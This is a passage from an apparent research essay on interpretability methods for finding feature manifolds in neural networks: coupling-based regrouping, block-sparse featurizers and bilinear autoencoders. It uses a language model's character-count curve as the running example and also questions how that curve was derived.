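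Couplings are mostly positive in a captured manifold, mostly negative in a shattered one and mixed in a diluted one. A strong coupling, whether positive or negative, is evidence that two features belong together, so the method groups features by the magnitude of their couplings. It then checks that the activations in each group lie mostly in a few dimensions.

In a small test with three features each for colors, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three groups, while similarity between decoder directions did not. On a Llama dictionary with 32,768 features, the method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which represents uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

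The reply to Mendel's post reports nearly the opposite result. Similarity between feature directions revealed the circles of days and months, while a measure of how often features are active together gave no interesting clusters. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different models, dictionaries and measures of joint activity, but they suggest that no single grouping rule is reliable. Either rule might work for Haiku's count features, because neighboring features are often active together and point in similar directions.

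Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround because it fails when features have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to parts of several unrelated concepts. For example, a feature might be active at counts of 35 to 55 and also in French text. It would have couplings with both the count features and the French features, but the method assigns each feature to only one group. If the method grouped it with the French features, the recovered count curve would have a gap between 35 and 55. Of the quantities that Bhalla and colleagues tested, sentence length is the closest to character count, and its features do show mixed selectivity.

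Scale would be another obstacle in Haiku. A dictionary of 10 million features has about 50 trillion pairs, so researchers would first have to select candidate features. Selecting them by how they respond to the character count would require knowing the variable in advance, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Building dictionaries from larger pieces

The alternative is to train a dictionary whose basic units can each hold a whole manifold. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions and reconstruct an activation as

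$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g .$$

Here $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains $b$ coordinates, which can be negative. In two of the three versions, only the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ stay active. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its direction indicates which value the concept has. Ideally, one block with at least six dimensions would hold Haiku's entire count curve, and each count would be a position inside that block.

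*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, reports a test on synthetic sums of known manifolds. Single blocks reconstructed between 93 and 97 percent of the variance of the manifolds they matched. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed about 53 percent, even with its best individual directions, as many as a block contains. The synthetic data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but doesn't show whether the assumption holds in a real model.

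Fel and colleagues measure fragmentation in real activations by the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy, including the bits that specify which units are active. Specifying one active block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while specifying 4 active directions out of 4,000 takes about 43. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best.

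Some of this saving comes from knowing which directions belong together, and a regrouped dictionary could achieve that part too. Naming two active features in a dictionary of 10 million takes about 45 bits if any pair is possible. It takes only 23 bits if the reader knows the order of the ten count features and that two neighbors are always active together, because the first feature then identifies the second. This fits the view of Bhalla and colleagues that much of the problem comes from how people read dictionaries.

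The closest parallel to Haiku's count curve is in the image model InceptionV1, where neurons and dictionary features each respond to curves at particular orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that stays active at every orientation. As the orientation turns through a full circle, the block's contribution traces a sum of waves, with 59 percent of the variance in the wave that completes one cycle, 18 percent in the wave that completes two and 12 percent in the wave that completes three.

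The network's neurons divide up the orientations, and later layers receive their input from those neurons. A description in terms of separate detectors is therefore not just something that a dictionary imposes. The conclusion that having many orientation features is an artifact of the dictionary may still be right for the dictionary features. Haiku's count features lack the support that neurons provide, since they are directions in the residual stream.

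When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks in DINOv3 up to 16 dimensions, the blocks' stable rank averaged only about three. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction where it is largest, so weaker dimensions add little to it, and a value of three does not rule out a block that holds a six-dimensional curve. For example, if each wave in the InceptionV1 block splits its variance equally between its sine and cosine, the block's stable rank is about 3.4, although the first three waves alone fill six dimensions.

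Fel and colleagues tested their method only on vision models and suspect that it would need changes to suit language. Even when a dictionary has room for a manifold, training may not put the manifold there, as *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out. GGF uses labeled objects to encourage each block to gather one concept, which brings back some of the prior knowledge that unsupervised methods avoid.

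In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) instead use features that are quadratic functions of the activation $x$. Each feature multiplies two projections of $x$, $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$. A sum of quadratic functions is also quadratic, so one can combine features and study the result from the weights alone, without running any text through the model.

The simplest case shows how a quadratic unit can detect a whole curve. If a count lies on a circle, with $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, each squared coordinate rises and falls as the count changes, but

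$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$$

at every count. One unit therefore detects that a point on the circle is present, and the two directions inside it show where the point is. In six dimensions, the same sum would give the squared length of the projection onto the count subspace, whose length Gurnee and colleagues treat as the model's confidence. A limitation is that these units give the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so they can't distinguish opposite points on a circle unless one goes back to the projections.

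Dooms and Gauderis's examples include the first digits of years, uses of the word "new", and negated verbs. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, later applied the approach to the language model Qwen 3.5. Units that combine several squared projections reconstructed activations better than units with one. Autoencoders with different assumptions learned different units that covered the same subspace. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that dictionaries agreed on whole manifolds but not on single features. The illustrations are hand-picked, so they don't show how often a unit holds a complete and readable manifold.

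No published example of Ising regrouping, block-sparse featurizers or bilinear autoencoders involves character counts. The character count would be a good test because its true value is known at every token and researchers have already described the curve that each method should find.

### What the curve may leave out

The curve is open to similar doubts. Gurnee and colleagues drew it by sorting tokens by character count and averaging, so it was bound to follow character count. It may be more regular than the representation the model uses. In Llama, copying a more regular helix into the original model hardly improved its line-breaking.

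Sorting activations by the wrong variable can produce a convincing curve if that variable is closely related to the one the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could in principle infer that a document used a proportional font and measure its lines in pixels. Sorting that model's activations by character count would still give an orderly curve, because lines with more characters are usually wider. In Haiku, the early heads combine the number of tokens with a correction for their lengths, so the model represents an imperfect estimate of the character count.

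The averages also combine prose rewrapped to 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. All of these widths contribute to the average for a count of 10, but only the seven widths of 120 or more contribute to the average for a count of 120. If the activations at ordinary tokens contain any information about the width, the averages for high counts will be shifted toward those for wide lines, and some of the curve's shape will come from the width. Gurnee and colleagues found the width represented only at newlines, so the effect may be small. But two of the three count features that share a stretch of the line depend on the width, which suggests there is some effect.

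To compare the curve and the features directly, one could replace the part of each activation that lies in the count subspace, using the nearest point on the curve in one test and the reconstruction from the ten features in another, and measure how much each replacement worsens Haiku's newline predictions. If the features worsened them less, the curve would be missing something the model uses. Plotting a separate curve for each line width could show what is missing. If the curves for widths of 50 and 100 differed, the underlying object would be a sheet with two coordinates, count and width, and the three features that seem to split one stretch of the count would be covering different parts of the sheet.
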